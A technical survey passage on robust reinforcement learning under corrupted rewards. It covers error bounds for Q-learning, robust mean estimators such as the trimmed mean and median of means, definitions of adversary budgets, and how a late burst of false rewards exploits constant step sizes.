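The first term on the right applies the two operators to the same table. They differ only in their rewards, so this term equals ‖R̃ − R‖∞, the largest error in any mean reward. The second term is at most γ‖Q̃ − Q*‖∞ by contraction. Moving it to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives

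‖Q̃ − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖R̃ − R‖∞/(1−γ).

Huang and Zhu proved this inequality for their attacker. It also holds for Huber contamination, because only the mean of the received rewards affects the limit.

In the five-state example, the learner never returns to state 1, so the error stays there. The earlier world with the states Low and High shows how an error spreads. Staying in High pays 3. Suppose that 1% of the time the adversary reports −100 instead, and that it leaves all other rewards alone. The mean reward for staying in High falls to 1.97. With γ = 0.5, the tables are:

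| | Low, stay | Low, switch | High, stay | High, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the mean reward | 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Q* | 2.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Limit of Q-learning | 2 | 1.97 | 3.94 | 1 |
| Error in the limit | 0.5 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 0.5 |

The largest error is exactly 1.03/(1−0.5), so the bound cannot be improved in general. The learner makes its mistake in Low, where all the rewards are genuine. It now stays there because moving to High no longer seems worthwhile. Huang and Zhu give a condition on the transition probabilities under which an attacker who can falsify rewards only in some states can still make the learner adopt any policy across all states.

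If the adversary confines its false rewards to the range [−r̄, r̄] of the true ones, c and R differ by at most 2r̄. Each mean reward is then wrong by at most 2εr̄, and the error in the limit is at most 2εr̄/(1−γ). For r̄ = 1 and ε = 1%, this bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. No true value can exceed r̄/(1−γ), so at ε = 1% the error is at most 2% of the largest possible value. That can still be too much if the actions' values differ by less. A learner that knows r̄ can enforce the range by ignoring any reward outside it, but Maity and Mitra note that this may fail when the true rewards are unbounded.

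Huang and Zhu also use the inequality in reverse, to find how strong an attack must be. Let D be the distance from Q* to the nearest table under which the adversary's preferred policy looks best. The adversary must then change at least one mean reward by (1−γ)D or more. To make staying in Low look at least as good as switching, the entries 2.5 and 3 must meet, so D = 0.25 and the required change is 0.125. With r̄ = 3 and ε = 1%, an adversary confined to the range can change a mean reward by at most 0.06, so it cannot succeed. The guarantee is cautious, since it covers ε only up to about 2%, while the best attack needs about 7.7%. If two actions are almost equally good, D is tiny and a slight bias can reverse their order, although each wrong choice then loses little reward.

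A large error in the values need not change any decision. In their 2026 paper, Maity and Mitra simulated a world with 25 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.7 and mean rewards between 0 and 10. They used corruption probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, and the corruption was always −10,000. Ordinary Q-learning incurred large errors. The theory predicts that it converges to values about 33, 167 and 333 below Q* in the three cases, while no true value exceeds 33.3. But an attack that treats every state-action pair alike lowers all the values together, so they still rank the actions correctly.

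In other simulations in the paper, the adversary targets particular events. In the grid game CliffWalking, each step gives a reward of −1 and stepping off the cliff gives −100. The adversary replaces the cliff penalty, with probability 10% to 30%, with a positive reward of up to 100,000. At 10%, a false reward of 1,000 raises the mean reward for stepping off the cliff to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 1,000 = 10. The total reward recorded during training can then rise while the learner's behaviour gets worse, so Maity and Mitra evaluated the learned policies in an uncorrupted copy of the game. With zero-mean noise, the recorded total would be correct on average.

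### Why smaller steps and more data do not help

A learner can average out zero-mean noise by reducing its step size and running for longer, but this does not remove the bias from false rewards. When γ = 0, for example, each entry is a weighted average of the rewards received so far, with weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1 once the starting value has faded. Noise contributes an error of about σ√(w₁² + w₂² + …), which smaller steps reduce by spreading the weight over more rewards. False rewards that arrive at a steady rate contribute a bias of (w₁ + w₂ + …)(R̃ − R). Because the weights add up to 1, this bias stays at R̃ − R even with smaller steps and more data. An adversary that controls the timing can do more damage by concentrating false rewards where the weights are largest.

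In the five-state example, the rewards received for L have a standard deviation of about 30, almost all of it due to the false rewards. This variation makes the entry for L fluctuate by about 6.8 when α = 0.1, 2.1 when α = 0.01 and 0.67 when α = 0.001. In all three cases, the entry fluctuates around −1 instead of 2.

Smaller steps can make the learner's decisions worse. In this model, each round independently has a 1% chance of giving both actions false rewards. At α = 0.1, a false round lowers the entry for L by 30 and raises the entry for R by 30, and each clean round then shrinks both displacements by a tenth. The ranking is wrong for 33 rounds before it recovers, so overall it is wrong a little over a quarter of the time. At α = 0.001, the entries lose only about a tenth of their displacement in a hundred rounds, and the ranking is wrong almost all the time.

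Noise can also cause serious errors if its tails are heavy. When Maity and Mitra ran ordinary Q-learning on uncorrupted rewards with finite variance but possibly infinite higher moments, its estimates deteriorated substantially. That error still shrinks as the step size falls, because the formula for the noise requires only a finite variance.

Even with clean rewards, a constant step size α leaves a small bias in the long-run average of the Q-table. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) shows that this bias is roughly proportional to α and that the learner can remove most of it by running the algorithm with step sizes α and 2α, doubling the first result and subtracting the second. A bias of bα in the first run is 2bα in the second, so the leading terms cancel. The difference between Q̃ and Q* is the same in both runs, so this procedure leaves it unchanged.

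## How accurately can a mean be estimated from contaminated data?

False values distort some estimators less than they distort the plain average. But no estimator can reduce the error to zero with more data, because an adversary can make two distributions with different means produce the same sample.

Suppose distribution A always produces 0, while distribution B produces σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The mean of B is ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, and its variance is just under σ². For example, if σ = 1 and ε = 1%, B produces 10 with probability 1% and has mean 0.1.

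If the clean data come from B and εn is a whole number, then with probability at least 1/2 the sample contains at most εn large values, and the strong adversary can change them all to 0. If the data come from A, the adversary does nothing. In both cases the algorithm receives n zeros, so it gives the same answer m. Its error is |m| under A and |m − σ√ε| under B. These errors sum to at least σ√ε, so one of them is at least σ√ε/2. In the example, the means differ by 0.1, so the error under one of the distributions is at least 0.05, however large n is.

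To succeed in nearly every large sample, an adversary must plan to use less than its full budget. If B produces its large value with probability ε/2 instead of ε, and that value is increased to keep the variance at about σ², the number of large values rarely exceeds the budget. The guaranteed error then falls only from 0.05 to about 0.035.

Huber's adversary can hide the same difference between A and B, even though it cannot choose which points to replace. Under B it always inserts a 0, so each observed point is 10 with probability 0.99 × 0.01. Under A it inserts a 10 with probability 0.99 and a 0 otherwise, so each observed point is 10 with probability 0.01 × 0.99. The observed data therefore has the same distribution in both cases.

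### Why thinner tails help

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, extend this argument to other distributions. Their adversary finds the value that a clean draw exceeds with probability ε/2 and lowers every larger draw to it. The altered data look like a clean sample from a distribution with a shorter upper tail and a lower mean. They prove that, for one-dimensional data, an adversary can do little more harm than this, up to constant factors.

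The unavoidable error therefore depends on how much the rarest draws contribute to the mean, which is roughly their probability times their distance from it. If we know only that the variance is finite, a fraction ε of draws can lie σ/√ε away, which gives ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. If the tails are sub-Gaussian, meaning no heavier than the bell curve's, the most extreme fraction ε lies only about σ√(2 log(1/ε)) away, so the error is of order σε√log(1/ε). For the bell curve, the top 1% of draws contribute about 0.027σ to the mean, compared with 0.1σ for distribution B.

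Knowing the range of the clean values also limits the error. If every clean value lies in an interval of width W, the algorithm can move any value outside the interval to the nearer end and then average, so the false values shift the average by at most εW. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, prove a high-probability version for Huber contamination, with error of order W(ε + √(log(8/δ)/M)) from M samples. This is consistent with the lower bound because the range of B is σ/√ε, so εW is again σ√ε. Knowing the range is useful when W is much smaller than σ/√ε.

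For bell-curve data the error is also of order ε, because the algorithm can use the known shape of the distribution. Two bell curves with different means differ in the middle, where most of the data lie, as well as in the tails. Their total-variation distance is about 0.4 times the gap between their means in units of σ, so the adversary can hide only a gap of order εσ. The median achieves an error of this order. In a large sample, an adversary that moves ε = 1% of the values from below the median to above it shifts the median to the 51st percentile of the clean data, about 0.025σ above the mean.

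The table omits the constant factors in these rates. Diakonikolas and Kane give the intermediate case, in which the k-th moment is bounded and the rate is ε^{1−1/k}.

| Assumption about the clean data | Rate | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | σ√ε | 0.1σ | 0.01σ |
| Bounded fourth moment | σε^{3/4} | 0.032σ | 0.001σ |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.021σ | 0.0003σ |
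| Bell curve | σε | 0.01σ | 0.0001σ |
| Known range of width W | Wε | 0.01W | 0.0001W |

Reducing the corruption a hundredfold reduces the error only tenfold if the variance is merely finite, but about seventyfold with sub-Gaussian tails.

### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean is among the oldest tools of robust statistics. The classical version discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a variant that pulls extreme values in instead of discarding them. Given M values, the corruption fraction ε and a failure probability δ, it works as follows:

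1. Split the values into two halves of M/2 each.
2. Compute ζ = 8ε + 24 log(4/δ)/M.
3. Sort the first half. Take as the lower cut-off a the value a fraction ζ of the way up the list, and as the upper cut-off b the value a fraction ζ of the way down from the top.
4. In the second half, replace every value below a with a and every value above b with b. Average the result.

With M = 1,000, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, ζ is about 0.185, so the cut-offs are roughly the 93rd smallest and 93rd largest of 500 values. The adversary can replace ten of the 1,000 values. If it sets one to a billion and that value is in the second half, the estimator counts it as b, the upper cut-off.

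With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

Cσ(√ε + √(log(4/δ)/M)),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution. The second term is the usual error from having a finite sample, with the same logarithmic dependence on δ as for the bell curve. The first term stays however much data arrives. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the two terms are equal at about 440 samples. A hundred times as many samples would reduce their sum only from 0.2 to 0.11, before multiplying by Cσ.

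The proof divides the error into three parts. The first comes from clipping the clean values, which affects only the tails and changes their mean by at most the order of σ√ζ. The second is ordinary sampling noise in the average of the clipped values. The third comes from the false values, which make up at most a fraction 2ε of the second half, even if the adversary puts them all there. Each shifts its term by at most b − a. Both cut-offs lie within σ√(2/ζ) of the mean with high probability, and ζ is at least 8ε, so the false values add at most about 0.71σ√ζ.

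The data are split so that the sampling noise can be bounded. The standard bounds require independent terms, and cut-offs computed from the same values would make every clipped value depend on all the others. The split is only a partial fix, because the adversary sees both halves and can adjust the cut-offs to suit the values in the second. However, the clean part of the first half confines the cut-offs to narrow bands. With high probability, whatever the adversary does, the upper cut-off b lies between the value that a clean draw exceeds with probability 2ζ and the value it exceeds with probability ζ/2. Raising a cut-off never lowers the clipped average, so averages with cut-offs fixed at the ends of these bands bound the result from both sides, and those averages have independent terms. The split may be unnecessary on clean data, since Lugosi and Mendelson credit Oliveira and Orenstein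 with a similar guarantee for the ordinary trimmed mean, which uses all the data at once.

### What the guarantee requires

The estimator needs a minimum amount of data. The lower cut-off lies below the upper one only if ζ is less than 1/2. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, log(4/δ) is 4.38, so the condition is

0.08 + 105.2/M < 0.5,

which requires about 250 samples. At M = 250 the first half has 125 values, and the formula places each cut-off about 62.6 values from its end, so the two meet in the middle. A smaller δ increases the minimum only slowly: at δ = 10⁻⁸ it is about 1,130. At ε = 1/16 or above, no amount of data is enough, since 8ε alone is already 1/2.

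Huber contamination requires a larger minimum number of samples, although its adversary is weaker, because the number of false values is random and may exceed εM. To allow for this, Maity and Mitra change the formula for ζ, replacing ε with 3ε/2 + 16 log(8/δ)/M and 4/δ with 8/δ. For the same ε and δ, ζ then falls below 1/2 only after about 2,030 samples. Much of that increase comes from loose constants in the proof.

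The guaranteed error bound is also far larger than the usual error. An explicit form of the theorem bounds the error by 10σ√ζ. At ε = 1%, ζ is at least 0.08, so the bound is at least 2.8σ, while the two-distribution argument shows only that an error of 0.05σ is unavoidable. For a large sample from a normal distribution, the cut-offs would lie about 1.4σ on either side of the mean. An adversary that makes all its replacements in the second half controls 2% of the values there and can shift the average by at most about 0.056σ. The theorem establishes how the error grows with ε, but its constants are too loose to predict the error in an application.

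The estimator's robustness also causes errors on clean data. On a large clean sample from B with ε = 1%, both cut-offs are 0, so the estimate is 0, although the true mean is 0.1. The plain average would have been close to correct. Any estimator that withstands the adversary must sometimes make this kind of mistake, because genuine rare values can be indistinguishable from false ones. An estimator that clips 8% at each end may remove a rare reward altogether, even if that reward matters a great deal.

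The algorithm needs only an upper bound on ε. The guarantee then holds with that bound in place of ε, so assuming 4% when the true value is 1% doubles the first term. The algorithm must also fix δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson note that earlier work showed this is necessary even with clean data. The guarantee can fail with probability at most δ, and Maity and Mitra point out that the output can then be arbitrarily far from the true mean. This matters when a learning algorithm uses the estimator thousands of times.

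Robustness to an adversary is closely connected to accuracy with high probability on heavy-tailed data. In the guarantee, ε and log(4/δ)/M enter in the same way. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) proves more generally that if a deterministic estimator succeeds with probability 90% against the strong adversary at some fixed ε, its probability of failure on clean data is exponentially small in n. This is because an estimator that succeeds on a sample despite any change to εn of the values also succeeds on every sample that differs from that one in at most εn places, and nearly all samples are within that distance of one of the original 90%. The converse is false for data with many coordinates, where some estimators that are optimal for heavy tails fail against an adversary.

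### The median and the median of means

The median is simpler than the trimmed mean and needs neither ε nor δ. It works well for symmetric distributions such as the bell curve, whose median and mean coincide. In a skewed distribution, the median usually differs from the mean. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 has median 0.69, so the sample median would be off by 0.31σ even with no adversary and unlimited data.

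The median of means reduces this problem by taking the median of block averages, which are more symmetric than single values. The number of blocks determines how many false values it can resist. One enormous value ruins the average of its block, so an adversary who places one false value in each of 13 blocks controls the median of 25 blocks, however large the blocks are. *Nearly Optimal Robust Mean Estimation via Empirical Characteristic Function* (Bahmani, 2020) describes estimators based on the median of means as lacking robustness to adversarial manipulation.

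Using more blocks removes this weakness. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, let the number of blocks grow with the number of false values. With up to 2.5 blocks per false value, and enough blocks for the chosen δ, the error is of order σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε) for every distribution with finite variance, which is the best possible rate. They prove that the estimator is also optimal when the variance is infinite but a moment of order 1 + r is finite, with 0 < r < 1. The error that remains in large samples is then of order ε^{r/(1+r)}.

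An example with a million values and ε = 1% shows where the √ε comes from. The adversary has 10,000 false values, so the estimator uses 25,000 blocks of 40, and each clean block average has a standard deviation of σ/√40 = 0.158σ. Averages of much larger blocks would be more accurate, but the adversary could corrupt most of them. If the false values are enormous and fall into blocks at random, they corrupt about a third of the blocks. The median of all the block averages is then near the 75th percentile of the clean ones. For normally distributed data, that is about 0.105σ above the true mean, four times the error of the plain median under the strong adversary.

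Thin tails do not help with this choice of blocks. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that an adversary can cause an error of order σ√ε for every distribution with a finite third moment, including the normal distribution. Smaller blocks do better on thin-tailed data, up to a point. With blocks of size m, the gap between the median and the mean of a block average shrinks like 1/m. Block averages have spread σ/√m, and the false values can corrupt up to a fraction εm of the blocks, so they can shift the median by about εσ√m. The two errors balance when m is about ε^{−2/3}, or about 22 values per block at ε = 1%, and both are then of order ε^{2/3}.

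For some distributions with exponential tails, no number of blocks reduces the error below order ε^{2/3}. De Juan and Mazuelas also find this limit in simulations with sub-Gaussian data, but do not prove it. For symmetric distributions that are not too flat near the centre, small blocks of fixed size reduce the error to order ε, even when the tails are heavy, as with Student's t distributions of finite variance.

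| Clean data | Best possible | Trimmed mean | Median of means | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | √ε | Can miss by a constant |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | ε^{2/3} | Can miss by a constant |
| Bell curve | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | ε | ε |

The median of means needs a different number of blocks to reach the rate in each row of the table, so the user has to know which row applies. The trimmed mean uses the same ζ for every row. It therefore suits a learner whose rewards are known only to have finite variance, and it is still more accurate if the tails are thin.

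The median of means tolerates more corruption than the trimmed mean, with a guarantee up to ε = 40%. De Juan and Mazuelas give a limit of 13% for the trimmed mean, which is roughly where 8ε reaches 1. But the version described here works only below 6.25%, because its two cut-offs cross when 8ε reaches 1/2.

### Data with many coordinates

These methods lose accuracy on vectors when applied to each coordinate separately. If the median of each coordinate is off by 0.01, the estimate of a vector with 10,000 coordinates is off by a distance of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. With d coordinates the error is of order ε√d, although the best possible error for bell-curve data is of order ε in any dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order ε√d.

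Discarding distant points fails for a vector of this size. With variance 1 in each of the 10,000 coordinates, a clean point typically lies about 100 from the mean. False points at that distance do not stand out, but if they make up 1% of the data and all lie in the same direction, they shift the average by 1. In principle, an algorithm could apply a one-dimensional estimator in every direction and find a point consistent with all the results. Tukey's median is based on this idea, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

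In the example, the false points raise the variance along their common direction from 1 to about 100. Spectral filtering detects such increases by computing the direction in which the data vary most, the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would produce, the false points cannot be shifting the average far, and the algorithm returns the average. Otherwise it removes some of the points that lie furthest out in that direction and repeats the calculation.

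The algorithm also removes some clean points, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. One version removes points only from the most extreme fraction ε, each with probability proportional to its squared distance from the average along the chosen direction. False points account for most of the excess variance, so in expectation the algorithm removes at least as many false points as clean ones. It always removes the most extreme point, so it eventually stops.

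If the variance is at most σ² in every direction, filtering achieves an error of order σ√ε. The number of coordinates, d, affects only the required sample size, which is about d/ε up to logarithmic factors, or a million for d = 10,000 and ε = 1%. For Gaussian data with known covariance, fast algorithms achieve an error of order ε√log(1/ε) under strong contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane report evidence that fast algorithms cannot remove the √log(1/ε) factor, since any statistical-query algorithm that improves on this rate needs more than polynomial time. In one dimension, the median achieves an error of order ε and is fast to compute.

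## What must be specified when the data arrive over time?

In the strong contamination model, the adversary reads the complete sample and alters it once, and the estimator is then applied once. A learner that receives rewards one after another has to update its table before the later rewards exist. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, point out that the static definition does not carry over directly, because it doesn't specify what the adversary knows at each moment or whether it moves before or after the learner. A sequential definition must also specify what counts as one corruption and whether the budget covers the whole run or each stage. Researchers have made these choices differently, so two results showing tolerance to "5% corruption" can involve very different adversaries.

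### What the adversary sees before it acts

Much of the work on sequential corruption concerns multi-armed bandits, which are simpler than the problems Q-learning solves because they have no states. In every round the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward from that arm's fixed distribution. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, fix the order of moves in each round:

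1. The learner chooses a probability for each arm.
2. Nature draws a true reward for every arm.
3. The adversary, who knows these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened earlier, replaces the rewards with others between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and receives that arm's reward.

The adversary has to act before the learner draws an arm at random, so randomness protects the learner. Suppose the learner picks a certain arm with probability 1% in each round. If the adversary falsifies this arm's reward in 100 rounds, the learner sees a false reward about once on average. If the adversary could wait for the draw, it would falsify the reward only when the learner had picked the arm, and the learner would see every false reward. A deterministic learner has no such protection, because the adversary can predict its choice.

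In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary observes the state, the action, the true reward and the true next state at every step. It can then replace the reward with any number and the next state with any other state. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, study bandits with a better informed adversary, which sees all the true rewards of the run before play begins. It also sees each choice of arm before it acts. By contrast, the adversary of Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, decides how to corrupt a round using only the history up to the previous round.

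The trimmed mean's guarantee holds even against an adversary that has read the whole sample, so knowing the future does not help an adversary defeat it. Q-learning has another source of error, the randomly sampled next state. Maity and Mitra (2024) give the adversary complete knowledge of the environment and of the learner's observations in every round, but their proof requires the error from the next state to have expected value zero, given the current Q-table. This condition would fail if the adversary knew future next states, because it could use earlier false rewards to shape the table to match them. The proof therefore holds only if "complete knowledge" excludes future rounds.

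### What counts as one corruption

Maity and Mitra's 2024 paper studies synchronous sampling and limits how many rounds the adversary can corrupt. In a corrupted round, the adversary may change the rewards of all state-action pairs. Each pair receives exactly one reward per round, so a cap of ε on corrupted rounds also caps the false rewards for each pair at ε.

When the learner sees one pair or one arm at a time, the model must specify which rewards the corruption budget covers. With ε = 5%, a budget over all 1,000 steps allows 50 false rewards, enough to falsify every reward from an arm tried only 40 times. Niss and Tewari prevent this by applying the budget to each arm separately, so at most two of those 40 rewards can be false.

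Zhang and colleagues define the adversary's budget as a fraction of episodes, where an episode is a sequence of steps that begins with a fresh start. In a run of 1,000 episodes with ten steps each, a 1% budget lets the adversary take over ten whole episodes, or 100 steps. Falsifying one step in each of 100 episodes would also change 100 steps but would require a 10% budget. Counting episodes suits attackers who control a whole interaction. In one of the paper's examples, a malicious chatbot user determines both the rewards and the transitions throughout a conversation.

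Lykouris and colleagues measure the size of the changes. They take the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, and these amounts must sum to at most C, the total corruption, over the run. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, C = 500 allows an adversary to change rewards from 1 to 0 in 500 rounds, or by 0.05 in each of 10,000 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, a strong adversary with ε = 5% could make only the larger changes, because it may corrupt at most 500 rounds. But it can change a reward by any amount, and a single change of a million would exceed almost any C.

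In Lykouris and colleagues' definition, the limit C must hold in every possible run. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, keep the rule that the adversary acts without knowing the current choice of arm, but let C vary from run to run. Their guarantee depends on its value in each run. If C is fixed, corruption can shift a plain average of T rewards by at most C/T, whereas corrupting a constant fraction ε of the rewards makes C grow in proportion to T. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work on corrupted transitions for tolerating only a vanishing fraction of corrupted data.

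Wei and colleagues extend total corruption to episodes in which the adversary may change both the mean rewards and the transition probabilities. To measure the corruption c in one episode, they apply the true and corrupted Bellman operators to every value function with values between 0 and 1, take the largest difference in any entry, and multiply it by the number of steps H. Rewards lie between 0 and 1/H, so moving one mean reward from the bottom of its range to the top gives c = 1. Redirecting a transition entirely to a different state gives c = H, because it can change the value of everything that follows.

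The amounts for single episodes can be added in two ways. Over T episodes, Wei and colleagues define

Cᵃ = Σ c_t and Cʳ = √(T Σ c_t²).

Suppose there are T = 10,000 episodes. If c = 0.01 in every episode, Cᵃ and Cʳ are both 100. If c = 1 in 100 episodes and 0 in the rest, Cᵃ is still 100, but Cʳ is 1,000. For the same Cᵃ, an adversary that concentrates its changes in fewer episodes therefore uses more of a budget on Cʳ.

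Another possibility is to define ε as a fraction of the data sources. In *Online Robust Mean Estimation*, Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) consider n sensors that each send a report every round for T rounds. The adversary controls the same set of at most εn sensors throughout. One of the paper's examples is a company that asks the same trial users to rate a series of new features, when some of the accounts may be fakes set up by competitors.

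### Whole-run budgets, prefix budgets and coin tosses

Zhang and colleagues use a whole-run budget, which lets the adversary corrupt up to εK of the K episodes, at any time in the run. Maity and Mitra use a prefix budget, under which the adversary may have corrupted at most εt of the first t rounds, for every t. With ε = 5%, the prefix budget allows no corruption before round 20 and at most 25 corrupted rounds in the first 500. A whole-run budget over 10,000 rounds would let the adversary corrupt all of the first 500.

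An early burst is especially harmful to a learner that makes permanent decisions. One standard bandit algorithm tries the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average is clearly below another's. Lykouris and colleagues note that an adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting only on the order of log T early rounds. Under Niss and Tewari's prefix budget for each arm, at most 5% of any arm's early rewards can be false. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, this shifts the arm's average by at most 0.05.

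In Huber contamination, chance determines when corruption occurs. Maity and Mitra's 2026 paper on data from a single path uses this model, with a coin toss at each step determining whether the reward is corrupted. The false reward can depend on the history, the time and the state-action pair. Their later paper on batching also lets the adversary falsify the learner's observation of the state.

*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) distinguishes three adversaries that each contaminate a reward with probability ε. The oblivious adversary fixes its distributions of false rewards in advance. The prescient adversary knows all the true rewards and when contamination will occur, but cannot influence when it occurs. The malicious adversary can also make contamination depend on the true reward. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability,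 ε = 5%, and every false reward is 0. If contamination is independent of the true reward, the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.475. If the adversary contaminates only rewards of 1, replacing a tenth of them, the mean falls to 0.45.

*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) uses a more general limit on contamination at each step. It requires the distribution of each observation, given all the earlier ones, to stay within an ε-neighbourhood of the true distribution. The adversary can react to the past but, unlike with a prefix budget, cannot save unused contamination for later.

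Independent coin tosses also make long bursts of corruption very unlikely. For example, with ε = 5% and 10,000 rounds, the chance that some run of 500 consecutive rounds contains 75 or more false rewards is less than one in a hundred billion. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) uses this to treat Huber contamination as a special case of a model that limits the corrupted share of every sufficiently long window of data.

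The main definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | What the adversary sees | Unit and budget | Who controls the values | Who controls the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maity and Mitra, 2024 | The environment and the learner's observations | Rounds; at most εt of the first t, for every t | Adversary, without limit | Adversary, within every prefix |
| Zhang and colleagues | The history and the current action, reward and next state | Episodes; at most εK of K | Adversary, without limit; also next states | Adversary, over the whole run |
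| Niss and Tewari | All true rewards, including future ones, and the chosen arm | Rewards; at most a fraction ε for each arm at every time | Adversary, without limit | Adversary, within every prefix for each arm |
| Coin tosses (Maity and Mitra, 2026) | The history and the current pair | Steps; each with probability ε | Adversary, without limit | Chance |
| Lykouris and colleagues | The history, current rewards and arm probabilities | Sizes of changes; total at most C | Adversary, between 0 and 1 | Adversary, before the learner draws an arm |
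| Wei and colleagues | The history up to the previous episode | Changes in the Bellman operator; total C | Adversary, within the reward range; also transitions | Adversary, before the episode |
| Kane and colleagues | All clean reports, including later ones | Sensors; at most εn of n | Adversary, without limit | Adversary, but only through the same sensors |

### Estimating a mean while the data arrive

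A statistician can give an estimate after every observation without losing much accuracy. *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) constructs an interval for the mean that can be updated after each observation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the sequence contains the true mean. The true distribution has variance at most σ², and the observations come from a distribution within total-variation distance ε of it.

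To test whether a number m could be the mean, Wang and Ramdas calculate a factor for each observation X:

exp(φ(λ(X − m))) / (1 + λ²σ²/2 + 1.5ε).

Here λ is a positive number chosen before X arrives, and φ is an increasing function whose values stay between −log 2 and log 2. The numerator therefore stays between 1/2 and 2, however large X is. Moving ε of the probability can raise the numerator's expected value by at most ε(2 − 1/2) = 1.5ε, and the last term of the denominator allows for this increase. If m is the true mean, each factor has expected value at most 1 given the past, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the product of the factors ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. A large product is evidence that the true mean is greater than m, and a similar product with −φ tests whether the mean is smaller.

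With suitable values of λ, the width of the interval falls to the order of σ√ε, which is also the best possible order for an interval calculated only once. The proven bound on this width is at most 28 times the lower bound, compared with at least 136 times for intervals based on Lugosi and Mendelson's analysis of the trimmed mean. But the proof assumes a limit on contamination at each step, so it does not cover an adversary that saves its budget for later steps.

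In the sensor problem, the mean can change every round, and the algorithm must commit to an estimate before the next reports arrive. Kane and colleagues define the total error as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all T rounds. If the clean reports have variance at most 1 in every direction, an algorithm that waits until the end can achieve a total error of order √ε. An algorithm that treats each round separately can make an error of that order in every round, for a total of order √(εT). For ε = 1% and T = 10,000, these totals are 0.1 and 10, ignoring constant factors.

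The separate estimates fail because the same false sensors can shift their reports slightly in one direction in every round. The reports look ordinary in any single round, but the pattern becomes clear over many. Kane and colleagues' fast algorithm uses earlier reports to reduce the influence of suspicious sensors, and achieves a total error of order √ε log T, or about 0.9 in the example. Another of their algorithms removes the log T factor for some distributions with independent coordinates, but it is slow and needs a number of sensors that grows exponentially with the total number of coordinates.

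This method depends on knowing which sensor sent each report. In the Q-learning model, rewards arrive without source labels, so the learner cannot learn which sources to trust. It can only compare the rewards it receives over time for the same state-action pair, and the result depends on how much weight it gives each one.

### A burst at the end of the run

Ordinary Q-learning with a constant step size gives recent rewards the most weight. The following calculation, which is not in Maity and Mitra's paper, shows how an adversary can exploit this with a prefix budget. It uses their step size α = log T/((1−γ)T). With T = 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.9, α is about 0.0092.

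Consider a state-action pair that always leads to a state of value 0, and suppose that the learner's estimate of that value is correct. The target is then just the reward. If y₁, …, y_T are the rewards received, the final entry for the pair is

Q_T = (1−α)ᵀ Q₀ + Σₖ α(1−α)ᵀ⁻ᵏ yₖ.

The last m rewards have a combined weight of 1 − (1−α)ᵐ in the entry. For m = 500 this is about 0.99, so the last 5% of the rewards have about 99% of the weight.

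With ε = 0.05, the adversary can corrupt 500 of the 10,000 rounds. It leaves the first 9,500 alone and corrupts the rest. After j rounds of this burst, it has corrupted j of the first 9,500 + j rounds. That share rises with j and reaches 5% only in round 10,000, so the adversary stays within every prefix budget.

Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the true reward is always 1, and the adversary reports −1 during the burst. The final Q-learning entry is then about −0.98 instead of 1. A plain average of all 10,000 rewards is 0.90, because only 5% of them are false. If each reward had instead been replaced by −1 independently with probability 5%, the Q-learning entry would also have been about 0.90, with a typical fluctuation of 0.03.

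The effect depends on the budget rule. In the table below, the adversary knows the learner's weights and chooses the worst timing that each rule allows, separately for each column:

| Rule with ε = 5% | Weight of false rewards in the final Q-learning entry | Their share of a plain average after 500 rounds | Their share after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | About 5% | About 5% | About 5% |
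| At most 5% of any 100 consecutive rounds | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| At most 5% of any 500 consecutive rounds | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| Prefix budget | 99% | 5% | 5% |
| Whole-run budget | 99% | 100% | 5% |

A prefix budget prevents the early burst but allows the late one. To protect ordinary Q-learning, a limit on corruption would have to apply to windows no longer than the learner's memory, which is about 1/α, or 109 rounds here. Even a much smaller prefix budget allows a serious attack, because the last 75 rewards are only 0.75% of the data but carry half the weight.

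A longer run makes the problem worse. The burst can last εT rounds, while the memory lasts about (1−γ)T/log T rounds, which is a smaller share of the run as T grows. For large T, the burst's weight is approximately 1 − T^(−ε/(1−γ)). With the same ε and γ, it rises from 99% at T = 10,000 to 99.9% at T = 1,000,000.

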